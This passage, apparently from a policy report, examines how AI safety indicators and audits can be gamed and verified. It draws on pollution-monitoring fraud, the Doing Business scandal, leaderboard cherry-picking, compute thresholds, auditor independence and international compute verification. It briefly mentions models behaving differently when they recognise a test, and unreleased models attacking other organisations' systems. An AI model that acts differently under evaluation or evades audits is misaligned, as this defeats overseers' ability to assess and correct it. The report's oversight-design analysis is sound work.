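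Most of these data concern American companies, but China also requires developers to assess and register AI services before offering them to the public, and regulators publish lists of the services that have passed. A national standard sets numerical targets. For example, testers ask a model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. But the standard mostly covers forbidden or harmful content, and the regulator does not routinely publish the results. Outsiders therefore learn which services passed but not by how much, and they learn little about whether a model could help build a weapon or escape control.

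China is more open than the United States with model weights. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai let people download the weights of many of their models, so foreign researchers can test these models without asking permission. But almost no data are available on what happens before release, including training compute, internal use, safety staffing and incidents. American export controls on chips give Chinese companies another reason not to disclose their computing power. New York's law will not fill the gap because, according to IRMI, it applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state.

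Coverage elsewhere is patchy. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to report to a ministry on how they manage risks. Outsiders depend mainly on what companies publish for information about the two firms in the United Arab Emirates that signed the Seoul commitments.

IFP proposes that American intelligence agencies gather more information on Chinese developers, partly to learn when they break commitments on managing risk. Spies might well discover an undisclosed training run. But their government could rarely reveal how it knew, so other countries would have to trust its claim. Investigators can use secret intelligence to decide where to look, but an indicator meant to convince both sides needs data that both can examine.

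## How can indicators be gamed?

Gaming an indicator means improving it without improving what it should measure. Once an indicator affects a company's reputation or legal duties, the company has a reason to improve the number, and the easiest way to do that may leave safety unchanged. Some gaming involves false data, but a company can also game an indicator with accurate figures.

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This idea became known as Goodhart's law. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) quotes a simpler version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more decisions depend on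 a social indicator, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it should monitor.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways measures can fail, only one of which requires an opponent.

Regressional Goodhart comes from measurement error. If a score is the true quality plus random noise, the model with the top score is probably good but also benefited from favorable noise. Suppose a regulator tests how often models refuse dangerous requests and rewards the one with the highest score. If the true refusal rates and the test errors both have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a model that scores 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points above average in truth (10 × 5²/(5² + 5²)). No choice of measure avoids this entirely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that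 this is the easiest form of Goodhart to deal with, since a statistician who knows the size of the error can correct for it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when someone pushes a measure so far that its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. Among models that refuse between 60% and 90% of dangerous requests, the ones that refuse more are probably safer. But a developer can reach 100% by making its model refuse nearly everything that mentions chemicals, including a nurse's question about an overdose. Customers may then switch to a rival's model with weaker safeguards, so the perfect score could leave the public worse off.

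Causal Goodhart occurs when a regulator changes a measure that has no effect on the goal. Companies that test their models thoroughly tend to publish long safety reports because they have more to describe. If a regulator demands at least 100 pages, reports will get longer, but the testing may not improve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same effect in AI training. If informative answers tend to be longer, training that rewards length will produce longer answers that are no better.

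Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with different aims responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A regulator who rewarded AI companies for the number of security flaws they fixed might get a similar result, because a company could leave easy flaws in its software and fix them in time for the count.

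### Blue skies in China

From 2001 to 2010, 113 Chinese cities had to report their own measurements of air pollution every day. The central government judged them partly by their number of "blue-sky days", when a pollution index stayed below 100. In the second half of the decade, a city earned full marks for air quality if more than 85% of the days in a year were blue-sky days.

In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) obtained the confidential measurements behind the index and looked for a jump at the cut-off. Weather affects pollution too much for a city to control it exactly, so days just under the limit should be about as common as days just over it. For PM10, the fine dust and soot that caused most of the bad days, 61 cities (55%) had significantly more days just under the limit than just over it. By chance, five or six cities would have shown this pattern. Sulphur dioxide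 and nitrogen dioxide rarely decided whether a day counted as blue, and their figures showed no such pattern, which makes a fault in the method less likely.

A city could have increased its blue-sky days honestly by closing factories for a few weeks, but that would not cause a sudden drop in the number of days just above the limit. The drop therefore suggests that officials altered the figures. Ghanem and Zhang call this evidence suggestive, because most cities had no independent measurements for comparison. They also found a loophole that let cities improve their results without inventing numbers. A daily PM10 average required only 12 hours of valid data, so a city could discard the most polluted hours and blame faulty equipment.

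*Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* found a jump at the same cut-off in official figures from 37 large cities. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) later estimated that manipulation affected between 4% and 16.8% of the blue-sky days Beijing reported each year.

### Days off in the United States

In the United States, the readings were probably accurate but unrepresentative. Many sites measured particle pollution only every sixth day to save money, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the schedule a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days.

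The air around sites that monitored pollution only on some days contained 1.6% less particle pollution on those days than on others. The gap exceeded 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and it almost vanished when the county's air had been good. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a site closed. Local governments probably contributed to the gap, because they were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to pollute less on days when the monitors were running.

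The EPA's own inspectors later reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2025). They found that at sites that measured every third day, fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on the days without measurements. Among the sites where air was dirtier on unmeasured days, 18% passed the national standard but would have failed if the difference had been counted. The inspectors added that these results did not show malicious behaviour at any particular site.

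### Three changes to China's score

The organisation that compiles an indicator can game it too. The World Bank's yearly *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. In October 2017, the draft of the next edition put China 85th, down from 78th. Senior Chinese officials had complained about the ranking, and the Bank was negotiating with its member governments for more capital.

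*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), written by lawyers whom the World Bank hired to investigate, describes how staff raised China's score in the 2018 edition. Staff calculated that adding Hong Kong's data would lift China to 70th, but the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons. A small group then looked for answers that were open to "reasonable question" and changed three of them, which raised China's score by nearly one point and returned it to 78th. For the 2020 edition, staff raised Saudi Arabia's score to move it past Jordan on a list of the most improved countries.

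Georgieva rejected the findings about her role, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. The World Bank (2021) ended the report that September. An organisation that ranked AI developers could come under similar pressure if it depended on funding from one of their governments.

### Picking and learning the tests

An AI developer can game an indicator by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 variants that Meta tested there privately before releasing Llama 4, and found that some developers could withdraw scores they did not like. Publishing only the highest score inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. If 27 such variants each have a random error with a standard deviation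 of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

An experimental variant of Llama 4 reached second place in April 2025, but the version Meta released for download ranked far lower. Meta said that it experiments with many variants and had optimised the higher-ranked one for conversation. It denied training any of them on test questions.

Chatbot Arena does not measure safety, but a developer could use the same method on a test of dangerous abilities, where a low score looks better. It could test a model with ten combinations of prompts, tools and time limits and publish only the lowest score.

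Developers can also game an indicator more easily if they know the test in advance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even limited extra data from the Arena can improve a model's result on a related test by up to 112%. A developer could similarly train a model to refuse every request in a public safety test, although the model might still answer those requests if they were reworded. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

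### Staying below the line

A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold in the California and New York laws, and avoid most of the duties those laws impose. California counts later fine-tuning towards the total, so splitting the work into stages does not help there. A developer could also train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model would gain abilities that its own compute figure does not reflect.

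Export controls on chips provide a precedent. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. About a month later, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said the new chip met the government's "clear test". The sales were legal, and the government tightened the rules a year later.

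Companies can also get around a rule by classifying a model as something the rule doesn't cover. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the usual safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model". Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published no safety report for about three weeks. Google said the model was still experimental and that the company had already tested it for safety. Both explanations have some merit, since GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model and companies do need trial periods. But customers were already using both models, and an indicator that counted only full releases of frontier models would have missed them.

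The same indicator can fail when nobody is gaming it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. The pause may well reduce risk, but an indicator that starts with a general release would miss any model the company used only internally. A better starting point would be the first day anyone outside the development team can use the model.

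### Moving the line

A company that is about to exceed a limit can also change the limit. Eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic called the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the company had weakened the standard at the last minute.

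Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, and to announce any adjustment. The blog post *AI Safety Frameworks* (The AI Downside, 2026) singles out this clause in its criticism of rules that companies write for themselves.

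Some revisions are harder to judge. Anthropic was among the companies that weakened their pledges to pause, and *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes its February 2026 revision to competitive pressure. The company argued that pausing alone would achieve little if less careful developers carried on. That is a serious argument about whether a pause would work, but it doesn't address whether the company kept its commitment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026 after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for hacking. The timing would fit gaming, but OpenAI also introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, which a company that only wanted looser rules would not have needed.

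Observers do not have to guess at motives if the baseline is the framework in force when training began, as in the indicator for the Seoul promise. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* makes part of this easier by archiving the company's former safety goals with their dates and original wording. Anthropic archives a goal once it has completed or "meaningfully modified" that goal. Because the company still decides which changes are meaningful, outsiders should keep their own copies.

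### More pages, more tests

Companies can also report a lot of activity that reveals little about safety. A developer might announce that it attacked its own model 10,000 times, when the attacks were small variations on 20 requests. It could also disclose a failed safeguard on page 240 of a 300-page report, where a regulator with a small staff may not find it for weeks.

A comparison is more informative than a count. One of Anthropic's archived goals was to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The company reported in October 2026 that it had succeeded, ahead of its January 2027 target. It judged the result itself, but the goal at least specified the standard the method had to meet.

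### Defences and what they cost

Before adopting an indicator, its designers can ask a few engineers how they would game it. Manheim recommends this exercise, which requires very few resources. He also warns against responding to every trick with a rule about which methods are allowed, since such rules can prevent people from finding better methods.

Testers can keep their questions secret and replace them regularly, as exam boards do. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model for the test, but outsiders then cannot check whether the questions are any good, and companies may find the results unfair. Manheim adds that secrecy becomes less effective as people work out what the test rewards. If a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer could also record the questions. To prevent this, testers can run the model on their own computers, but the developer must then hand over the model's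 weights. Alternatively, they can use each question only once, which is expensive. New questions may also be harder than the old ones, so testers need to reuse some questions in each round to compare results.

Random timing makes it harder for a company to behave well only on inspection days. Suppose a developer weakens its safeguards on 60 days a year to save computing power. If testers check on ten days announced in advance, the developer can avoid them all. If they choose ten unannounced days at random, they have about an 84% chance of catching at least one of the 60. The EPA has agreed to restrict access to its monitoring calendar for a similar reason. Daily checks would be more reliable but more expensive. Zou cites EPA figures of about $41,000 a year for a site that measures every day and $21,000 for one that measures every sixth day. Random checks avoid most of that extra cost but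 are harder to organise, and an AI company would have to give testers access at any time.

Another defence is to pair indicators that are hard to improve together. Testers could measure how many dangerous requests a model refuses and how many harmless requests on the same subjects it answers. A model that refuses everything would get 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. Someone must still decide how many harmless requests a model may refuse, and companies will disagree. Pairing fails if one trick improves both numbers. Manheim gives the example of cheating in exams, which testing students in more subjects does not prevent. Two figures from the same company's unaudited records have the same weakness.

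### Looking for a pile-up

A regulator can also look for gaming after it has happened, as Ghanem and Zhang did. For example, it could collect compute figures for 50 models near California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and sort them into bands of equal width.

| Training compute (10²⁵ operations) | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 8.5–9.0 | 9 |
| 9.0–9.5 | 8 |
| 9.5–10.0 | 17 |
| 10.0–10.5 | 3 |
| 10.5–11.0 | 7 |
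| 11.0–11.5 | 6 |

The two bands next to the threshold contain 20 models, 17 of them below it. If developers ignored the threshold, each of these models would have had roughly a 50% chance of being on either side. The probability of finding 17 or more below it would then be:

P = (1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1)/2²⁰ ≈ 0.0013

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to place 17, 18, 19 or 20 of the 20 models below the threshold, and 2²⁰ is the total number of arrangements. A result this lopsided would happen by chance about once in 780 times. Smaller models may be somewhat more common than larger ones, but even if each model had a 55% chance of being below the threshold, the probability of such a result would be only about 0.5%.

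The test needs more data than AI regulators are likely to have. If five of six models fell below the threshold, the result could easily be chance, since the probability of a split at least that lopsided in that direction is 11%. A pile-up below the threshold is also weaker evidence of misreporting here than in the Chinese data, because developers choose how much compute to use, whereas cities could not control the weather. Many of the 17 may have legally stopped below the threshold. The regulator would need chip-hour records to find out whether any of them had understated a larger run.

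Bunching just below a threshold would be more suspicious in tests of dangerous abilities, because developers can't fully control those scores. If dozens of models score just below their companies' own thresholds and almost none score just above, someone has probably repeated tests until the result was acceptable or adjusted the thresholds afterwards.

### Can a gamed indicator still do good?

Kelley and Simmons's *Politics by Number* provides the best evidence that an indicator can change what governments do even if it can be gamed. It studies the US government's yearly report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers and has had a "watch list" for poor performers since 2004. The ratings are not very scientific, and governments can improve theirs by passing a law that they barely enforce. Yet in any given year, countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to make trafficking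 a crime as countries outside it, and countries on the watch list were more than four times as likely. In the third year after a country first dropped to the watch list or below, its chance of passing a law was about twice as high.

Kelley and Simmons acknowledge that their statistics cannot prove that the report caused these laws, but they checked whether the United States had mainly criticised countries that were about to act anyway and found almost no sign of this. They measured laws, not the number of victims, so their study shows only that ratings can change a structural indicator.

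The *Doing Business* ranking also influenced governments before its collapse. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that countries chose reforms strategically to improve their position. Some of those reforms may have helped real businesses, but the importance governments attached to the ranking also made it worth manipulating.

Zou found that the American gap between monitored and unmonitored days came mostly from lower pollution on monitored days, with little sign that polluters made up for it on the five days in between. People therefore breathed slightly cleaner air one day in six, but the official figures still made the air look cleaner than it usually was.

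The value of a gamed AI safety indicator depends on what a company has to do to improve it. An auditor hired only to meet a deadline may still find problems. But if a company trains its model to refuse a list of known questions, a regulator may see the better score and conclude that a dangerous model is safe to release.

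## Does it matter who does the checking?

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India.

### The factories in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit. An audit firm visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But the factory chose the auditor and paid an average of about $480 for an audit that would have cost about $800 to do properly. At that price, some auditors were probably making up readings.

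Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random. The change had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
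- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these factories, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely put a factory within the legal limit. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 7% of factories above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new system, false readings fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of all readings. Better auditors don't explain the improvement, because audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the factories assigned to them than at those that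 had hired them.

The effect on pollution itself was smaller and less certain. Six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the new system. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group contributed to this figure, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the way violations were punished, with honest audits making factories cleaner mainly where the regulator was likely to act. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was up to one and a half times the limit.

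The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because every factory in the new system got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped.

### Would it work for AI?

AI companies have the same reason to prefer a lenient auditor, but the market for auditors is much smaller. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment. The twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments would have to share a handful of qualified auditors. If only three firms can do the work, each will hope to audit the largest developers again, even under random assignment. Auditors also need months to learn how a developer's systems work, so a new assignment every year would waste much of their time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. They add that auditors in a concentrated market have more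 reputation to lose, but that American experience shows reputation is not enough without oversight.

Repeating a sample of the auditor's work would be easier to copy. Suppose an audit reports 50 test results and the auditor has falsified five of them. If a second team repeats ten of the tests, chosen at random, it has a 69% chance of repeating at least one of the five with falsified results. The second team would need access to the same version of the model, but only for a few days.

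However, the colleges in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same standard method. AI has few such methods. A second team could confirm that the auditor ran a test and reported the score correctly, but the test itself might miss the danger.

### Instruments instead of people

Another solution is to automate the measurements. Officials in many Chinese cities appear to have altered their pollution figures in the 2000s to report more "blue-sky days", and the central government later introduced automatic monitoring stations. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares the reported levels of PM10, or fine dust and soot, just before and just after each of 654 stations became automatic. Installing a new instrument doesn't make the air dirtier, so a jump in reported PM10 on that date suggests that the earlier figures were too low.

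Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately after monitoring was automated and stayed higher. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) adds that there was an estimated increase in more than 70% of the 123 cities, so the problem was not confined to a few dishonest ones. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that the false figures had led people to take too few precautions.

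But officials could still tamper with automatic stations. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes officials spraying water near the sensors and, in the city of Xi'an, stuffing cotton or gauze into them. In response, the central government handed the stations in 2016 to six private firms that it selected and paid. These firms also sold monitoring equipment, and local governments began buying more from the firm that ran their stations. The probability that a city had given its monitor such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After these purchases, the stations recorded cleaner air, while satellite measurements showed no change. The researchers roughly estimate that collusion in these cities undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement.

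The Chinese monitoring firms had two of the protections from Gujarat, since the cities they monitored neither chose nor paid them. They were still not independent, because the cities could reward them in another way. An AI evaluator might likewise sell consulting to a developer it audits, depend on it for free computing credits, or hope to work there. A rule on auditors' independence therefore has to cover everything of value that passes between auditor and developer, not just the audit fee.

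Automatic measurement suits quantities with a physical unit, such as electricity or chip-hours, though a company could still tamper with the meter or train a model on unmetered chips. No instrument can measure whether a company's safeguards are adequate, so someone has to judge that.

### Five steps from a claim to a measurement

Self-reporting and independent verification are the two ends of a scale. Suppose a company says it tested a new model for hacking ability and the result was below the company's own threshold. The evidence for this claim could take five forms.

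| Step | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement | The company says so in a blog post | Anything |
| Documented statement | It publishes the test, the date and the score | It may have left out worse scores |
| Review of documents | Outsiders read its internal test records | The records may be false or incomplete |
| Audit with access | Outsiders repeat tests and interview staff | There may be problems in areas they did not examine |
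| Continuous measurement | Instruments record every training run and test | Someone may have tampered with them or avoided them |

Most of the scorecards of AI companies rely on the first two steps. The expert reviews of climate reports are at the third, and the treated factories in Gujarat were at the fourth. A dishonest company only has to write a false sentence at the first step, but at the fourth it has to deceive people who can ask follow-up questions, and probably needs several employees to keep quiet.

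### Four levels of assurance

"An independent auditor checked it" can mean anything from three weeks with a chatbot to years inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish these cases. An auditor would state the level along with the findings, so that readers know how much to trust them.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What the auditor can conclude | What could escape |
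|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | There are no glaring problems with this model | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the models' inner workings; samples of training logs; computing records; staff interviews | The company ran the tests it reported and followed its own rules in the areas examined | Secret training runs; skilled fraud |
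| AAL-3, high | Several years; millions of dollars a year | All models, and the right to examine anything | No major training run is missing from the company's account | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; millions of dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections of chips and unannounced visits | The company is complying even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

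Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the front. In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain. They have AAL-4 in mind for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China.

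The levels show what kind of audit each promise needs. In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or release a model whose severe risks exceed their own thresholds. An AAL-1 audit could find evidence that a released model is more dangerous than the company said, and an AAL-2 audit could check whether the company followed its own procedure before the release. An auditor would need AAL-3 to verify the part about development, because at lower levels a company could fail to mention a training run.

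An accurate audit of a model can also give a misleading picture of the company. The auditor may examine the well-protected public chatbot while employees use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. The company may loosen a filter the week after the audit. Or it may guard its public service well but leave the servers that store the model's weights exposed, so a thief could run the model without safeguards. The OpenAI models that attacked other organisations' systems in July 2026 were unreleased, so an AAL-1 audit of the company's public products would not have covered them.

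Many contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test or audit AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research. These organisations would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal. The proposal also acknowledges that its cost estimates are loose. But it is unusually frank about what each kind of audit would miss, which firms selling audits don't normally advertise.

### Outside testing today

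Government institutes and private evaluators already test some models before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, and the US and UK institutes jointly tested a model from each company later that year. These institutes do not depend on fees from the developers, and they can draw on secret government knowledge of weapons and hacking. But the agreements were voluntary, so the institutes needed the companies' consent to test their models.

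Private evaluators such as METR usually work under individual contracts. Brundage and colleagues write that the terms are rarely public and that developers can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. An outsider who sees only favourable reports therefore cannot tell whether the evaluators found no problems or the companies held back the bad results. Standard contract terms would help, for instance by requiring publication of every completed assessment with a note of what the company removed.

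### What the law requires

Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers, unlike California and New York. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, uses the same compute threshold as the other two states' laws and applies the audit requirement to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The act passed by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, with the backing of AI companies, according to the magazine Governing.

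From 1 January 2028, each of these large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act and examines its internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor's report must describe each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

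Under the Act, as in California, large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the auditor has to check whether a company kept promises it wrote itself. This goes well beyond the White House accord, which only requires signatories to hire an auditor by the end of 2026. But the Act doesn't make a lax framework stricter, so a company with low standards could pass.

Illinois has also kept the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, in which the company hires its own auditor. The Act requires auditors to have expertise in the safety of frontier models and, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), to be free from specified conflicts of interest, but Gujarat had formal safeguards too. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI has no such standards yet. Two auditors could therefore do very different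 amounts of work and both report substantial compliance.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer that skips its first audit faces a fine of up to $1 million. That maximum is about what an AAL-2 audit would cost, and 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that needs an audit. Later violations can cost up to $3 million each, but bad publicity may worry a developer more than the fines.

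Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits. It suggests that companies review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers secret. A company worried about these risks might look for an auditor who writes as little as possible, even though, from the public's point of view, the purpose of an audit is to help regulators find problems.

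Other laws already require outside checks. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms undergo independent audits, and Vietnam requires audits and independent testing of high-risk AI systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers could follow a future federal standard instead of the Illinois rules only if it required audits at least as rigorous.

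### What independence costs

The people who know most about frontier models tend to have worked for the companies that build them, so barring anyone who has worked for a developer in the past five years would exclude many of the best candidates. Brundage and colleagues call for "cooling-off periods" when people move between developers and auditors, and suggest teams in which a lead auditor hires specialists in fields such as biology or computer security. The Gujarat results suggest that who pays auditors is a bigger concern than where they used to work, since the same audit firms became more honest when the companies they audited no longer chose and paid them.

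Illinois could raise the money through its emergency agency, which can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the Act. If lawmakers extended these fees to audits, the state could collect $1 million from each developer, choose the auditors itself, and keep some of the money for repeat tests. The state would then need enough expertise to choose well, and companies could put pressure on officials instead of auditors. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that has supervised the accountants of American public companies since the early 2000s.

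Companies have reason to worry about secrecy, because an auditor with access to several rivals could leak one company's methods to another or lose a copy of a model. Other industries handle this by giving auditors locked-down computers, having them work on the company's premises, and penalizing leaks. A newer method runs the tests inside a protected area of a chip, so that the auditor cannot copy the model and the company cannot see the test questions. The software group OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

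Cost is a weaker objection. AAL-2 audits of all twenty Seoul signatories would cost roughly $20 million a year, which the largest could easily afford. A start-up with 30 employees might be unable to pay for even an AAL-1 audit, but a shared fund could cover part of the bill.

Keeping findings current is harder. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies constantly change their models and filters. A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release. Brundage and colleagues propose separate reviews of new models and serious incidents as they arise, and automatic monitoring of daily changes. Each finding would also list the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change. If an auditor approved a model that could not browse the internet, the approval would end on the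 day the company let the model browse.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can notice problems that auditors miss, because auditors mostly see what a company shows them. An engineer may know that a training run is missing from the list given to auditors, or that a manager told staff to rehearse their answers before an interview. Employees can also report an auditor who never asked for the test logs.

The three American states treat whistleblowers differently. California protects employees who report dangers, while New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Illinois goes furthest, requiring large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and send a quarterly summary to officers and directors. Employees can also call a hotline at the attorney general's office, which matters because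 an internal channel alone would be of little use if the directors were the problem.

Legal protection does not remove every risk of speaking up. Many employees own shares in their company and could lose a lot of money if a scandal reduced its value. In a small industry, they may also fear that no other developer would hire them. For audits at AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues propose rewards for people who reveal hidden computing or theft. Rewards could offset some of the financial loss but would also attract mistaken or invented claims.

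A whistleblower's report is most useful for deciding where an auditor should look. If an employee says that the company trained an undeclared model in March, the auditor can ask for that month's computing records and interview the people who were on duty. If the company refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors already do when a client withholds its books.

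## What could states verify about each other's AI development?

An audit that satisfies an American regulator would do little to reassure the Chinese government, which did not choose the auditor and cannot repeat the tests. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, writes that Beijing sees safety tests built around American companies' closed models as serving those companies' interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in a safety pledge that no outsider can check. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, also report that the two governments agreed to set up their incident channel amid a trust deficit and accusations of AI theft.

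Mistrust matters most when keeping a promise puts a country at a disadvantage. If one country delays a model for safety tests and its rival secretly skips them, the careful country falls behind and still faces the danger from its rival's model. Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University, argues that governments don't need to trust each other before they cooperate. Cold War rivals didn't trust each other either, so they used seismometers, satellites and inspectors to check on each other.

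### Why start with chips?

Building a frontier model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, while compute needs chips, buildings and electricity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons for starting verification with compute. Frontier models require it, large amounts are easy to detect, its owners can deny others access, it is measurable, and only a few companies have enough of it. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, about a millionfold increase.

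A developer needs about 32,000 chips to reach the California and New York threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, by the same arithmetic that gave 71,000 chips for a 100-megawatt site. Those chips and their servers would draw about 45 megawatts.

Satellite photographs and power records can reveal a large data center, but not what its chips are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, therefore concludes that watching from outside can support an AI agreement, but that verifying limits on training also requires the cooperation of the country being inspected.

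The UN board describes a simple form of cooperation in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud company would confirm the notification before providing the chips. This could work well for rented chips. But a company with its own data centres would be confirming its own notifications, and a developer could avoid the rule by renting chips in a country that had not joined.

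### Six layers of checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, work out in much more detail how such checks could fit together. Most of them work at the American research organisation RAND, and they interviewed 18 experts to test their ideas. Their plan covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Each country would declare its large data centres and what it ran on them, and its rival would then try to answer four questions:

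1. Did the declared training and use happen as described?
2. Do the declared models, data and code obey the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres also run something undeclared?
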